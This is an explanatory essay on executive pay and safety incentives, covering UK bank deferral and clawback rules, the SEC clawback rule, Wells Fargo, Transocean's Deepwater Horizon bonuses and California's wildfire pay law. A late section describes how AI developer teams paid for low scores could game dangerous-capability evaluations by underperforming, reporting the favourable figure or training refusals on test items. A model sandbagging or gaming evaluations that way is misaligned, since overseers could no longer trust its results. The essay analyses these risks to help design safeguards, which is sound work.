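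The rules apply to "material risk takers", people whose work can significantly affect how much risk a bank takes, whatever their job title. This group includes directors, senior managers, and the heads of important business units and of control functions such as compliance and internal audit. The *Remuneration* rules of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also cover people who can approve or veto large loans. Banks must also consider including anyone in the top 0.3% of their earners.

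The bank must defer at least 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. The deferred part vests over at least four years, no faster than in equal yearly instalments. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments. Exemptions apply to small banks and to people who earn no more than £660,000 in total, provided that variable pay such as bonuses makes up no more than 33% of it.

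Banks are expected to cut unvested pay when there is reasonable evidence of misbehaviour or a material error, when the bank or business unit suffers a material failure of risk management, or when its financial performance falls sharply. The first two can also trigger clawback of pay that has already vested, but poor results alone can't. The PRA (2025) requires banks to make "all reasonable efforts" to recover the money, taking into account how close the person was to the failure and how much responsibility they had. Pay remains subject to clawback for seven years from the date of the award, even if the banker leaves, and a bank can extend this to ten years for a senior manager if an investigation is under way.

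Under guidance in the PRA's *Remuneration* (2025), a bank can penalize staff for a failure of risk management even if the bank loses no money from it. For example, if a trader exceeded her limits for months and happened to make a profit, the bank could still cancel her bonus and her manager's. This is important in any industry where disasters are rare, because a company that waits for harm will seldom have a reason to use its penalties.

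The guidance also covers people who did not take part in misconduct but knew about it, or should have known, and failed to report or address it. Staff therefore risk their pay by keeping quiet, the opposite of OpenAI's old exit terms, which threatened the equity of people who criticised the company. The guidance could still be unfair to a junior employee who reported a problem late because she feared her boss. Banks must let people under investigation put their case, and should weigh culpability when deciding how much to take. But a bank's remuneration committee can add new grounds for cutting pay at its discretion.

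A bank should also freeze the vesting of all awards to anyone under investigation until it reaches a decision. Otherwise, a banker could delay the inquiry until her next instalment had vested, and the bank would then have to recover the money from her instead of withholding it.

### The shorter deferral periods of 2025

Until October 2025, higher-paid senior managers waited up to seven years to receive a full bonus, and received none of the deferred part for the first three. Some then had to hold deferred shares for another six to twelve months before selling them, which is why the PRA (2025) described the rule change as a cut from eight years to four.

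The table shows how much of a £1 million bonus remains unvested just after each anniversary, assuming the bank does only the minimum required. Under the old rules, it had to defer £600,000. It now has to defer £468,000, which is 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the remaining £340,000.

| Years after the award | Unvested under the old rules | Unvested under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
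| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 | £0 | £0 |

The regulators had proposed five years for senior managers, but shortened the period further after banks and other respondents asked for shorter periods. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) gives their reasons. The change would bring Britain closer to other countries' rules and help its banks compete for staff. It might also encourage banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary, so that they could cut more pay after a failure. The PRA also found that 70% of the bad outcomes of recent risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half within three.

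Those figures support the new rules less than they seem to. More than half of bad outcomes emerge after the third year, by which time a senior manager has received at least three of her four deferred instalments. A bank that discovered a problem three and a half years after awarding the £1 million bonus could cancel only £117,000 of it, compared with £480,000 under the old rules. The analysis also can't include problems that nobody has found yet, so the true share that surfaces within four years may be below 70%.

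The regulators respond that banks can still penalise her in other ways. They can claw back vested pay for seven years and cut unvested bonuses from other years, even if the mistake had nothing to do with those years. If she received the same £1 million bonus every year, she would have about £1.17 million of unvested pay just after each award under the new rules, compared with £3 million under the old ones. She would still have a substantial amount to lose while she stayed at the bank, but that amount would shrink quickly once she left and stopped receiving new bonuses.

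Banks could also apply the shorter periods to bonuses they had already awarded but not yet paid. A banker who made a decision in 2022, expecting her bonus to remain at risk until 2029, might receive all of it much sooner. A long deferral period therefore reliably deters staff only if they believe that the company and the regulator will keep it in place.

### How long should pay be held back?

Deferral helps because faults take time to surface, but staff want compensation for waiting. Suppose an executive has hidden a fault, and each year there is a 20% chance that it surfaces if it hasn't already. The chance that it surfaces within three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If she discounts future pay at 5% a year, so that $105 next year is worth $100 to her today, she would want about 16% more pay to wait three years.

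| Length of deferral | Chance the fault surfaces in time | Extra pay she wants for waiting | Expected cost to her of hiding it, if the bonus stays at $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% | 5% | $190,000 |
| 3 years | 49% | 16% | $422,000 |
| 4 years | 59% | 22% | $486,000 |
| 7 years | 79% | 41% | $562,000 |
| 10 years | 89% | 63% | $548,000 |

The last column is the chance of losing the bonus multiplied by what the bonus is worth to her today. It rises quickly at first, then levels off, and falls after about eight years. By then, most faults that will surface have already surfaced, and a bonus that far away is worth less to her.

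The company can offset part of the extra pay by investing the deferred money. If it earned 3% a year, deferring a $1 million bonus would have a net cost of about $59,000 for three years and $144,000 for seven. But honest staff may want more than the table suggests, because they could lose their bonuses over someone else's mistake or an unfair investigation.

A bank can weigh these costs and benefits itself, but the case for regulating the deferral period is that shareholders don't bear the full cost of a bank's failure, so they may accept less care than the public would want. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, in *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, model an employee who wins business for a bank and decides how carefully to check it, which the bank can't observe. Carelessness leads to more defaults later, and the bank chooses when to pay her by balancing her impatience against what it learns by waiting.

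*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) argues that whether deferring a manager's pay for longer leads to more care depends on how the bank responds, because the bank can change other parts of the pay package. The paper finds that a moderate deferral requirement reliably improves risk management only if the manager has good enough alternatives elsewhere.

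Suppose she could earn $1 million today at a company the rules don't cover. If her bank has to defer her bonus for three years, it must raise the bonus to about $1.16 million to keep her. She now stands to lose a larger bonus if she is careless, so the bank has increased her incentive to be careful, whether it wanted to or not. A sought-after AI researcher would be in a similar position.

If she has poor alternatives, the bank doesn't need to compensate her for waiting, so the same bonus is worth less to her. Whether she takes more care then depends on how quickly faults are discovered. In the table, lengthening the wait from three years to seven still makes hiding a fault more costly, because many faults surface in the extra years. If almost all faults surfaced in the first year, the longer wait would only make the bonus less valuable and weaken its effect.

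Very strict requirements backfire in either case. Once the wait is long enough, paying a banker to be careful becomes so expensive that the bank settles for less care. The model doesn't establish whether seven years is too long, which depends on how impatient bankers are and how quickly their mistakes emerge.

Hoffmann and colleagues also ask when pay rules should supplement capital requirements, which make shareholders put up more of their own money. In the earlier example, shareholders with $3 billion at stake favoured a bet that lost $2 billion on average. If they had put up $10 billion of the bank's $100 billion, the same bet would leave them with either $14 billion or $2 billion, and they would bear the whole average loss. They would reject the bet, and so would a CEO who shared their interests. Capital requirements directly address the gap between shareholders' interests and the public's,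 whereas pay rules are meant to make the CEO more cautious than her employers want.

### What happened to pay and risk

Economists at the Bank of England studied pay records from six large UK banks and found some evidence that deferral requirements had increased bankers' total pay (*Does the bonus cap work?*, on the Bank's staff blog, Bank Underground). This would be expected if bankers want compensation for waiting.

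The bonus cap, by contrast, didn't reduce total pay, because banks raised salaries to make up for smaller bonuses. This made the other rules less useful, since a bank can cancel an unpaid bonus but can't normally take back a salary. Few people were near the limit, though. Bank Underground's *Does the bonus cap work?* (2023) reported that in a given year, only about 4% of the material risk takers who received bonuses had bonuses between 175% and 200% of their fixed pay.

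Pay records can't show how bankers would have behaved under different rules, so the Bank ran laboratory experiments in which people chose investments for an imaginary bank. *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2018) reports the first of these. Participants who received a bonus in proportion to their returns, with no penalty for losses, took more risk than those who faced a bonus cap or malus.

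The difference shrank or disappeared when participants had to reach a high target to get any bonus, probably because someone who expects to miss the target with a safe choice has no bonus to lose by gambling. An engineer offered a large bonus for launching by a fixed date might take risks for the same reason, even if the company could cancel the bonus later. The cap may also have made participants put less effort into finding better projects, according to Bank Underground's *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (2019).

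Harris, Tanaka and Soane ran a second experiment, with 253 participants, to test bonuses that depend on beating one's peers. Competition made people take more risk and greatly weakened the effects of the cap and malus. But participants took less risk when they could get a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. This shared condition gives each person a reason to worry about the risks their colleagues take as well as their own.

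The participants were university students, according to Jones, a reporter who covered the second experiment. They played for far smaller sums than a banker's bonus and faced no threat to their careers. Neither experiment tested clawback. The experiments are more useful for showing how one part of a pay package can cancel out another than for predicting how much a real bank's risk would fall.

The best evidence on real banks comes from *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (2021), in which Kleymenova and Tuna study the UK's 2010 pay code by comparing banks with companies the code did not cover. They measured how much each company contributed to the risk of a wider financial collapse and how badly such a collapse would hurt it. Both measures rose after 2010 for banks and nonbanks, but less for UK banks.

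This is closer to measuring harm to outsiders than the studies of share-price volatility described earlier. However, pay may not explain the whole difference, because regulators were also making banks hold more capital in those years. Nonbanks did not face the same capital rules, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of pay and capital.

Unforced departures also rose among UK bank CEOs after the code came in, compared with CEOs at other UK financial companies. This could be a drawback of the rules if good managers left for better-paid jobs, but it could also be one way the rules reduced risk if the CEOs who most wanted to gamble left.

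*How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) claimed that no empirical evidence showed pay restrictions to be either necessary or sufficient for controlling bank risk. The claim is fair, but it sets a demanding standard. Pay restrictions can be worth having if they reduce risk somewhat, and the experiments and the UK data both make it fairly likely that they do.

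### The American rule on corrected accounts

The US took a narrower approach to clawback. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted Rule 10D-1. It applies to listed companies in every industry, including Anthropic since its listing. If a company has to correct a material error in its accounts, it must recover the extra incentive pay its executives received over the previous three financial years because of the error.

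Suppose an executive gets $1 million because her company reports a profit of $10 billion. The company later finds that the profit was $9 billion, for which she would have received $600,000. Under the "no fault" approach that the SEC was planning when the National Law Review described it, she would have to return the $400,000 difference even if she knew nothing about the error. The article contrasts this with the UK's approach, which requires that the banker have some connection to the problem.

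The American rule is hard for a friendly board to avoid, because the board doesn't have to accuse anyone of misconduct and can work out the sum to recover from the accounts. The UK rules depend much more on judgement, and a board may be reluctant to judge its own CEO harshly. But only the UK rules cover dangerous behaviour that never affects the accounts.

The American rule also covers only pay that depends on financial measures, such as profit or the share price. It leaves out shares that vest only because an executive stays in her job, so it would probably recover little from executives paid the way Anthropic's are, even if the company misstated its profits.

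A clawback with a narrow trigger can also change how people misbehave. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studied American companies that had adopted clawback policies voluntarily before the SEC rule. After adoption, managers relied less on favourable accounting estimates, which might later need correcting, to increase reported profits. They relied more on real decisions, such as cutting research spending, which never lead to a correction because the accounts describe them accurately.

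Replacing optimistic estimates with research cuts may be worse for shareholders, since an optimistic estimate changes only the reported figures while a research cut can damage the business. The harm could be greater at a company that makes dangerous products, because executives might cut spending on safety testing. These companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so their managers may have differed from others in ways the researchers couldn't fully account for, but a compulsory rule would also give managers an incentive to switch methods.

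### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, set its branch staff aggressive targets for selling extra accounts and cards to existing customers. Thousands of employees met the targets by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 people over roughly five years for such misconduct.

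Branch staff had good reason to cheat, because reaching the targets affected their bonuses and chances of promotion, and they could lose their jobs for missing them. The independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) blamed the bank's sales culture and performance management, and found that senior executives had been slow to see that the problem went beyond misconduct by individuals.

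Within three weeks of the settlement, the board cancelled $41 million of CEO John Stumpf's unvested equity. In April 2017, after its investigation, it clawed back another $28 million that the bank had already paid him. It also cancelled large awards held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch business. Most of what the board took from Stumpf was pay the bank still controlled, which supports the case for holding back a large share of an executive's pay.

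The SEC's rule would not have helped, even if it had been in force, because Wells Fargo did not have to correct its published profits over the unwanted accounts. They brought in little revenue for a bank of that size. The board could recover pay because its own policies allowed it for other reasons, including harm to the bank's reputation.

The penalties also came late. The *Los Angeles Times* had described the pressure on branch staff in 2013, almost three years before the board took any of Stumpf's pay. The board acted only after a public scandal and angry questions in Congress. Executives who expect their board to wait for a scandal have little reason to look hard for problems that might stay hidden.

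Recovering pay from top executives also did not change what the bank expected of its other employees. That required ending the sales targets, which the bank did for branch staff in October 2016.

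## Transocean's safety bonus and the problem of measurement

Wells Fargo paid branch staff to meet targets for opening accounts, whether or not customers wanted them. Adding safety to a company's targets may not prevent this kind of mistake. The offshore drilling company Transocean did so, and its executives earned safety bonuses for 2010, the year its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

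### The bonus formula

Each executive had a target bonus. For Steven Newman, the chief executive, it equalled his salary. The table shows how the company's results determined the share of the target that executives received. The figures come from Transocean's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report that it filed after the SEC asked for a fuller explanation.

| Measure | Weight | 2010 result | 2010 target | Payout on this measure | Contribution to bonus |
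|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 12.5% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 95.2%, cut to 0% | 0% |
| Potential severity of incidents | 12.5% | 35.4 | 38.0 | 134.8% | 16.9% |
| Cash flow | 50% | $226m | $1,050m | 0% | 0% |
| Net cost of new rigs | 10% | $793m | $685m | 0% | 0% |
| New software system | 15% | Early and reliable | On time | 187% | 28% |
| Total | 100% | | | | 44.8% |

(The filing gives the software payout as 173%, but the results for its three parts work out at 187%, which is the figure that fits the total.)

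The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries for every 200,000 hours worked, or about a year's work for 100 people. A death counts as one injury, the same as a cut that needs stitches. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so a rate of 0.74 means about 150 injuries. The nine Transocean employees who died on Deepwater Horizon accounted for about 6% of those injuries.

The severity measure was meant to capture how bad each incident could have been. Local managers scored every incident from 1 point, if it could have required minor first aid, to 30, if it could have killed someone, and the company reviewed their scores. This is better than counting injuries, because a heavy falling object that narrowly misses a worker still gets a high score. But the scale stopped at 30, and the year's incidents added up to 7,133 points. Even if Transocean scored each of the nine deaths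 separately, they came to 270 points, less than 4% of the total. Another 17 deaths, at 30 points each, would still have left the company within its target.

In its April 2011 pay report to shareholders, Transocean acknowledged the "tragic loss of life" but claimed that by these measures "we recorded the best year in safety performance in our Company's history" (quoted in Transocean (2011), a letter to the SEC). The company had tracked potential severity only since 2007. Its published score for 2008 was 34.0, slightly better than the 35.4 for 2010, and 2010 has the better score only if both years use a stricter method introduced in 2009. Deaths among its employees rose from two in 2008 to four in 2009 and nine in 2010.

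### What the executives received and gave back

The formula would have paid 115% of the safety target. Newman recommended paying nothing for the injury rate because of the deaths, and the board's compensation committee agreed, which reduced the safety payout to 67.4%. The committee had been harsher in years with fewer deaths. It cancelled the safety payout for 2008, largely because of two deaths, and executives' entire bonuses for 2009, after four deaths. A committee can use its discretion to correct a bad formula, but executives can't easily predict what it will decide.

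*Transocean's safety-bonus buffoonery* (Barr, 2011) put the five top executives' bonuses at $898,282 in total. Within days of the report, after widespread criticism, the executives announced that they would donate the safety portion to a fund for the families of the 11 men. The donation came to more than $250,000 (Offshore, 2011), and the executives kept the rest.

Newman's bonus was $374,062, part of a $5.8 million package, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). The safety portion should have been about $141,000, or 2.4% of the package. In February 2011 the committee had raised his salary by $200,000, more than he gave up.

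His equity penalised him for the disaster far more than the safety bonus did. In February 2010 he received options with a strike price of $83.32, and by the end of June the share price was $46.33. His 2008 share awards, which depended on how Transocean's shares performed against its competitors' over three years, paid nothing, while the safety bonus still paid out. His equity penalised him only because the disaster was expensive for shareholders.

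### Small injuries and rare disasters

The oil industry had already received a warning about relying on injury rates. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to review safety at its five American refineries.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, corrosion, excessive pressure and equipment failures, which can lead to fires and explosions. The two require different work, since handrails and gloves prevent many small injuries but don't stop a corroded pipe from bursting.

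BP had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety, and it took their improvement as a sign that its refineries were under control. The panel found that this gave the company a "false sense of confidence". BP's system also probably led people to underreport incidents and near misses. Senior managers received figures that combined several refineries, which could hide a problem at one of them. People at Texas City knew more, and the site's 2005 business plan listed as a key risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months".

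Many hourly workers at Texas City believed that BP rewarded or punished their supervisors for their units' commercial performance, and that this encouraged the supervisors to ignore safety problems. The panel collected these impressions after the explosion, and its job did not include finding the cause. But many of the refinery's managers also told the panel that production had long come before safety.

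Five years later Transocean made a similar mistake. In its annual report for 2009, it had described its injury rate as its "best-ever", though four employees died that year. In the same passage, it had cited Deepwater Horizon as the latest example of its skill at drilling difficult wells.

Companies use injury rates partly because disasters are too rare to be a useful measure of safety. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has a 3% chance. Each offers its manager a $50,000 bonus for a year without a disaster. The careful manager gets the bonus 99% of the time and the careless one 97% of the time, so being careful raises a manager's expected bonus by only $1,000 a year. It could easily take decades for the companies' disaster records to differ. Injuries happen often enough to compare from one year to the next, but rewarding managers for reducing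 them may not reduce the number of explosions.

The panel recommended that BP also track "leading" indicators, which show whether safeguards are working before anything goes wrong. An example would be the share of safety valves that staff inspected on time. These indicators are closer to the cause of a disaster, but they still depend on someone doing the inspections properly.

### When only one task can be measured

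*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why rewarding measurable work may damage a company's other work. In its model, an employee has several tasks and is paid a fixed sum plus a rate multiplied by her measured output. A higher rate makes her work harder on the measured task but draws effort away from her other tasks.

Suppose an engineer splits ten units of effort a week between building features and looking for dangerous flaws, and her company can count only the feature work. Without a bonus she splits her effort evenly, because each kind of work gets more tedious the more she does of it. For every $100 the company pays per unit of feature work, the difference between her effort on features and her effort on finding flaws grows by one unit in favor of features. The company needs both kinds of work, and the value of her week is $1,000 times her effort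 on features times her effort on finding flaws.

| Bonus per unit of feature work | Effort on features | Effort on flaws | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 5 | $25,000 |
| $200 | 6 | 4 | $24,000 |
| $600 | 8 | 2 | $16,000 |
| $1,000 | 10 | 0 | $0 |

The bonus doubles the number of features, so it will look like a success to anyone who counts them. The company can lower her fixed pay to offset the cost of the bonus, but that won't restore the lost work of searching for flaws.

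The best bonus in this example is zero because her total effort never changes. If a bonus of $200 also persuaded her to put in an eleventh unit of effort, she would spend 6.5 units on features and 4.5 on flaws, and the value would rise to $29,250. With the same eleven units, a bonus of $600 would reduce the value to $21,250. So a weak incentive can be better than a strong one or none.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general rule for choosing the rate. If the company can measure one task precisely and can't measure the other at all, the best rate is

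rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is what another unit of measured work is worth to the company, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work that the employee drops for each extra unit of measured work, which depends on how tiring she finds each combination of tasks. Suppose another unit of feature work is worth $1,000 but displaces half a unit of searching for flaws, which is worth $3,000 a unit. The rate would be $1,000 − $1,500, or −$500. A company can't usually charge people for being productive, since they could produce less, so it should offer no bonus.

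In a more extreme version of the model, the employee doesn't mind how she divides her effort, so even a $1 bonus moves all ten units to the measured task. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed salary, even though the company could measure the other task accurately and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus.

This result depends on people doing some useful work without a bonus. If the engineer would never look for flaws on a fixed salary, a bonus for features would not reduce the time she spends looking for them. The result also depends on the tasks competing for her effort. Writing clear code might make flaws easier to find, in which case a bonus for clear code would also encourage her to look for flaws. The company could also check the quality of her work. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay by the piece often inspect the pieces carefully.

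A company can also separate the tasks. In the model, companies do better when they put the measurable work in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weak ones. An AI developer could pay product engineers for features and pay other people a salary to look for flaws.

Under the model, a safety bonus also looks like an odd remedy for equity pay. A company can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for competing tasks. Staff at AI developers already have a strong incentive to raise the share price. If a developer can't measure safety well, reducing that incentive may encourage safety more than adding a bonus for the few parts of it that can be measured.

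### Social and environmental targets

Many large companies now tie part of executives' bonuses to environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets, such as cutting emissions, hiring a more diverse staff or reducing injuries. In *ESG Overperformance?*, the law professors Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett examined these targets at S&P 500 companies and found that executives almost always met them, but missed their financial targets much more often. A bonus that executives receive almost every year works much like a salary. Many boards probably set ESG targets they expect executives to meet, though some companies may be unusually good at improving their social performance.

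*The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, examines the ESG targets in executive pay at the S&P 100, the largest American companies. The targets covered only a few of the ways in which a company affects the public, so the multitask problem applies, and executives may neglect whatever the targets leave out. Most companies also disclosed too little for outsiders to judge whether the targets were demanding, so a board friendly to its CEO could use them to pay her more.

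Other research is more encouraging. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor found that S&P 500 companies that added social and environmental criteria to executive pay later reduced emissions, developed more green technology and rose in market value. But companies choose when to adopt such criteria, and a board that does so may already be planning to cut emissions, so the criteria may not have caused all of the improvement.

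The type of target may explain why these findings differ. A factory produces emissions every day, and an instrument can measure them, so a manager who reduces them can show it within a year. A manager who helps prevent a disaster has no comparable measurement to show, so the evidence on emissions is a weak guide to how well a bonus would reduce catastrophic risk. California's law tying utility executives' pay to wildfire safety and Microsoft's decision to tie pay to security are closer tests.

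### Measures an AI developer could use

An AI developer might first try tying safety bonuses to evaluation scores. These evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network, and a low success rate is reassuring. But a team with a bonus for low scores can get them by not trying very hard to make the model succeed. The team can also choose which figure to report. If the model breaks in on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The team could truthfully report either figure, but the bonus would reward it for reporting the lower one. The team could also train the model to refuse the exact requests in the test, without making it any less capable of the attack.

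The developer could have a separate team choose the tests and keep them secret, and reward that team for finding failures. The team would gain from reporting many trivial failures or exaggerating a minor one. Someone would have to judge how serious each finding was, which would bring back the discretion that a numerical target was supposed to replace.

Counting incidents is more dangerous, because a bonus for few reported incidents rewards people for not reporting them. Suppose 20 engineers each have a $20,000 bonus that falls by 10% for every incident the team reports. An engineer who reports a near miss costs herself $2,000 and her colleagues another $38,000. The team could also reduce the count by monitoring its models less closely. If reports fell, the models might have become safer or the team might have been monitoring them less, and no one could tell which from the count alone. Transocean's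 severity scores had a similar weakness, because the managers responsible for each rig or site scored its incidents themselves.

Paying people for each report would have the opposite fault of encouraging too many, since staff could split one problem into five. That might still be the better error for a developer, because a reviewer can discard trivial reports but can't recover one that nobody filed. A safer approach is to leave the number of reports out of the bonus and penalise only concealment, as the British guidance on bankers' pay does for staff who knew about misconduct and failed to report it.

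Deadlines for safety work are easy to check, but a bonus for meeting them can discourage thorough testing. If a developer pays a bonus for finishing a model's tests by 1 March, a team that falls behind can meet the date by running fewer tests, and an engineer who finds a serious flaw in late February would cost everyone the bonus by insisting on another month. Workers at Texas City told the panel that people could take a computer-based training test, see the correct answers and then retake it. In some cases, supervisors took the tests for them. The completion records would not have shown whether anyone had learned the material. A minimum period for testing would avoid the pressure to finish early, though a team could still waste the time.

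A developer could instead test its safeguards without warning, for example by hiding 20 known flaws in a model's code and counting how many the reviewers find. This measures a skill that matters, and reviewers can't improve the result by keeping quiet about problems. They might still get better at spotting planted flaws and worse at finding real ones, so the developer would need to keep changing the kinds of flaws it plants.

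Transocean's decision to cancel the safety payout in 2008 suggests another option, which is to pay no safety bonus after a serious accident, whatever the other figures show. This works best for harm that a company can't hide, such as a death on a rig. An AI developer might be able to hide the theft of a model or an attack that its staff stopped in time, and a large penalty would give the developer a reason to try. But the penalty would have to be large to matter. In the earlier example, lowering the yearly chance of disaster from 3% to 1% was worth only $1,000 to a manager with a $50,000 bonus. If she stood to lose a $2 million equity grant instead, the same reduction would be worth $40,000 to her.

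## California's law tying utility executives' pay to wildfire safety

Transocean's directors chose the company's safety measures and scored the results themselves. California's electric utilities, by contrast, need a state regulator's approval for the design of their executives' bonuses. A utility without this approval can lose valuable legal protection when its equipment starts a fire.

California's three largest for-profit utilities have caused at least seven of the state's 20 most destructive fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers kill wildfire bill after utility complaints* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019) in July of that year. The law created a $21 billion fund to pay for damage from fires caused by utilities and attached safety conditions to some of the protection it gave them.

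### What the law requires

To get the full protection, a utility applies each year for a certificate, formerly called a safety certification. Section 8389 of the Public Utilities Code, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2026, lists seven conditions. Five concern matters such as the utility's wildfire plan and its board's safety committee, and two concern executive pay.

The first pay condition covers bonuses and other incentive pay for all executive officers. The incentive plan must "promote safety as a priority" and protect the utility's finances, using performance measures that are "measurable and enforceable". The second condition, which applies to new or amended contracts, strictly limits guaranteed cash and makes a significant part of pay depend on the utility's long-term performance and value. Executives must wait at least three years to receive that part, which can be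 company stock. Unlike the British rules for bankers, the section doesn't require that deferred pay be cancellable after a failure.

Under the law, a plan "may" tie all incentive pay to safety and "may" deny all of it if the utility causes a catastrophic fire that kills someone, but a plan can qualify without doing either.

The Wildfire Safety Division, part of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), reviewed the first plans. The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety now reviews plans, but it doesn't set or approve salaries. Documents listed on the Office's *Executive Compensation* page show that the Division rejected a plan from Bear Valley, a small utility, in April 2021. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) revised its 2023 plan twice and got approval only on 20 September of that year, which left its executives little more than three months to respond to it.

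### What the certificate is worth

After a fire, the CPUC decides whether the utility acted reasonably and can pass the costs on to its customers. If the utility has a certificate, the commission presumes that the utility acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise. A certificate may also limit how much the utility must repay the wildfire fund if the commission finds that it acted unreasonably, according to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ*.

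Suppose a fire causes $10 billion of damage, of which insurance covers $1 billion and the fund pays $9 billion. Without a certificate, the utility has a 50% chance of having to repay the full $9 billion, an expected cost of $4.5 billion. With one, the chance falls to 25% and the repayment can't exceed $4 billion, so the expected cost is $1 billion. The certificate would save shareholders $3.5 billion on average for each such fire.

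Redesigning a few executives' bonuses costs very little by comparison, so utilities have a strong reason to get their plans approved. They have much less reason to do more than the regulator asks. The certificate shows only that a utility has documented the required steps. According to the regulator's FAQ, it does not guarantee that the utility has done everything possible to prevent fires. The law also provides no way to revoke a certificate during its one-year term.

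### Edison's 2025 bonus plan

In December 2025 the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety approved executive pay structures for Southern California Edison, PG&E and two other utilities, according to its *Energy Safety Approves Executive Incentive Compensation Structures* (2025). Southern California Edison is the main business of Edison International, and the table condenses the utility's 2025 scorecard from Edison International's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). A score of 100 pays the target bonus, and the maximum score is 200.

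| Measure | Points at target | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Employee safety | 10 | 16 |
| Fires started in high-risk areas (target 37, result 29) | 6 | 12 |
| Fire prevention work and warnings of power shut-offs | 24 | 35 |
| Cybersecurity, work quality and capital spending | 15 | 18 |
| Profit | 25 | 41 |
| Reliability, customer service and other operations | 20 | 21 |
| Total | 100 | 143 |

Edison classes the first four rows as "safety and resiliency", which gives that category 55% of the target bonus. Its weight was 10% in 2018, 30% in 2019, 45% in 2020 and 50% in 2021, so most of the increase came around the time the law took effect. The first increase may have come before the law, if directors set the 2019 goals in February, as they did in 2025.

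Most of the wildfire points reward work that can prevent fires, such as insulating wires, burying lines and trimming trees. These measures are closer than Transocean's injury rate to what the panel on BP's refineries recommended. But the scorecard may have left out the work Edison most needed to do. A leading theory of the January 2025 Eaton fire is that it started at a century-old transmission line that Edison had not used for 50 years, and no measure on the scorecard rewarded removing disused lines.

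The count of fires also gives every ignition the same weight, whether it burns a patch of grass or thousands of homes. If Edison had recorded 30 fires instead of 29, it would have earned 11.25 points instead of 12, assuming points fall evenly between the best score and the target. That would have reduced the bonus of Pedro Pizarro, Edison International's chief executive, by about $14,000.

Annual bonuses are also a small part of executives' pay. Pizarro's target bonus was about $1.9 million, and his long-term equity award was worth about $9.7 million. Safety and resiliency measures made up half of his bonus scorecard, which differs slightly from the utility's. About 8% of his target incentive pay therefore depended directly on those measures, and only 5% on the wildfire measures. The equity award consisted of options, restricted stock units, and shares that depended on earnings or on how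 Edison's stock performed compared with other utilities' stock.

### Pay after the Eaton fire

The Eaton fire began on 7 January 2025, killed 19 people and destroyed much of Altadena, a community near Los Angeles. A county fire department report later concluded that Edison's equipment had sparked it, according to Stone's (2026) *Edison CEO says we may never know exactly how Eaton Fire sparked*.

That report came out in August 2026, six months after Edison's directors scored the 2025 bonuses. One of the plan's basic goals was to have no system failures that seriously injured members of the public. The directors recorded "no qualifying events" and made no deduction, although Edison described its equipment in its own filing as a likely source of the fire. They scored Pizarro's bonus at 140% of target and those of the utility's executives at 143%, before any adjustment for individual performance.

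The directors then cut the bonuses of Pizarro and the utility's two top executives by about 40%, and those of some other executives by about 20%. Pizarro's bonus fell by $1.07 million to $1.61 million, or 84% of his target. He supported the decision but said it did not reflect on anyone's performance, according to Insurance Journal's *Edison Is Slashing Top Executive Bonuses After Deadly LA Fire* (2026). As at Transocean, any penalty for the deaths came from the directors' discretion rather than the formula.

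Pizarro's total pay still rose by 20%, to $16.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison executive pay soars despite devastating Eaton fire* (2026). Edison's profit had risen from $1.3 billion to $4.5 billion, helped by higher electricity prices and the 2019 law's protection from wildfire costs.

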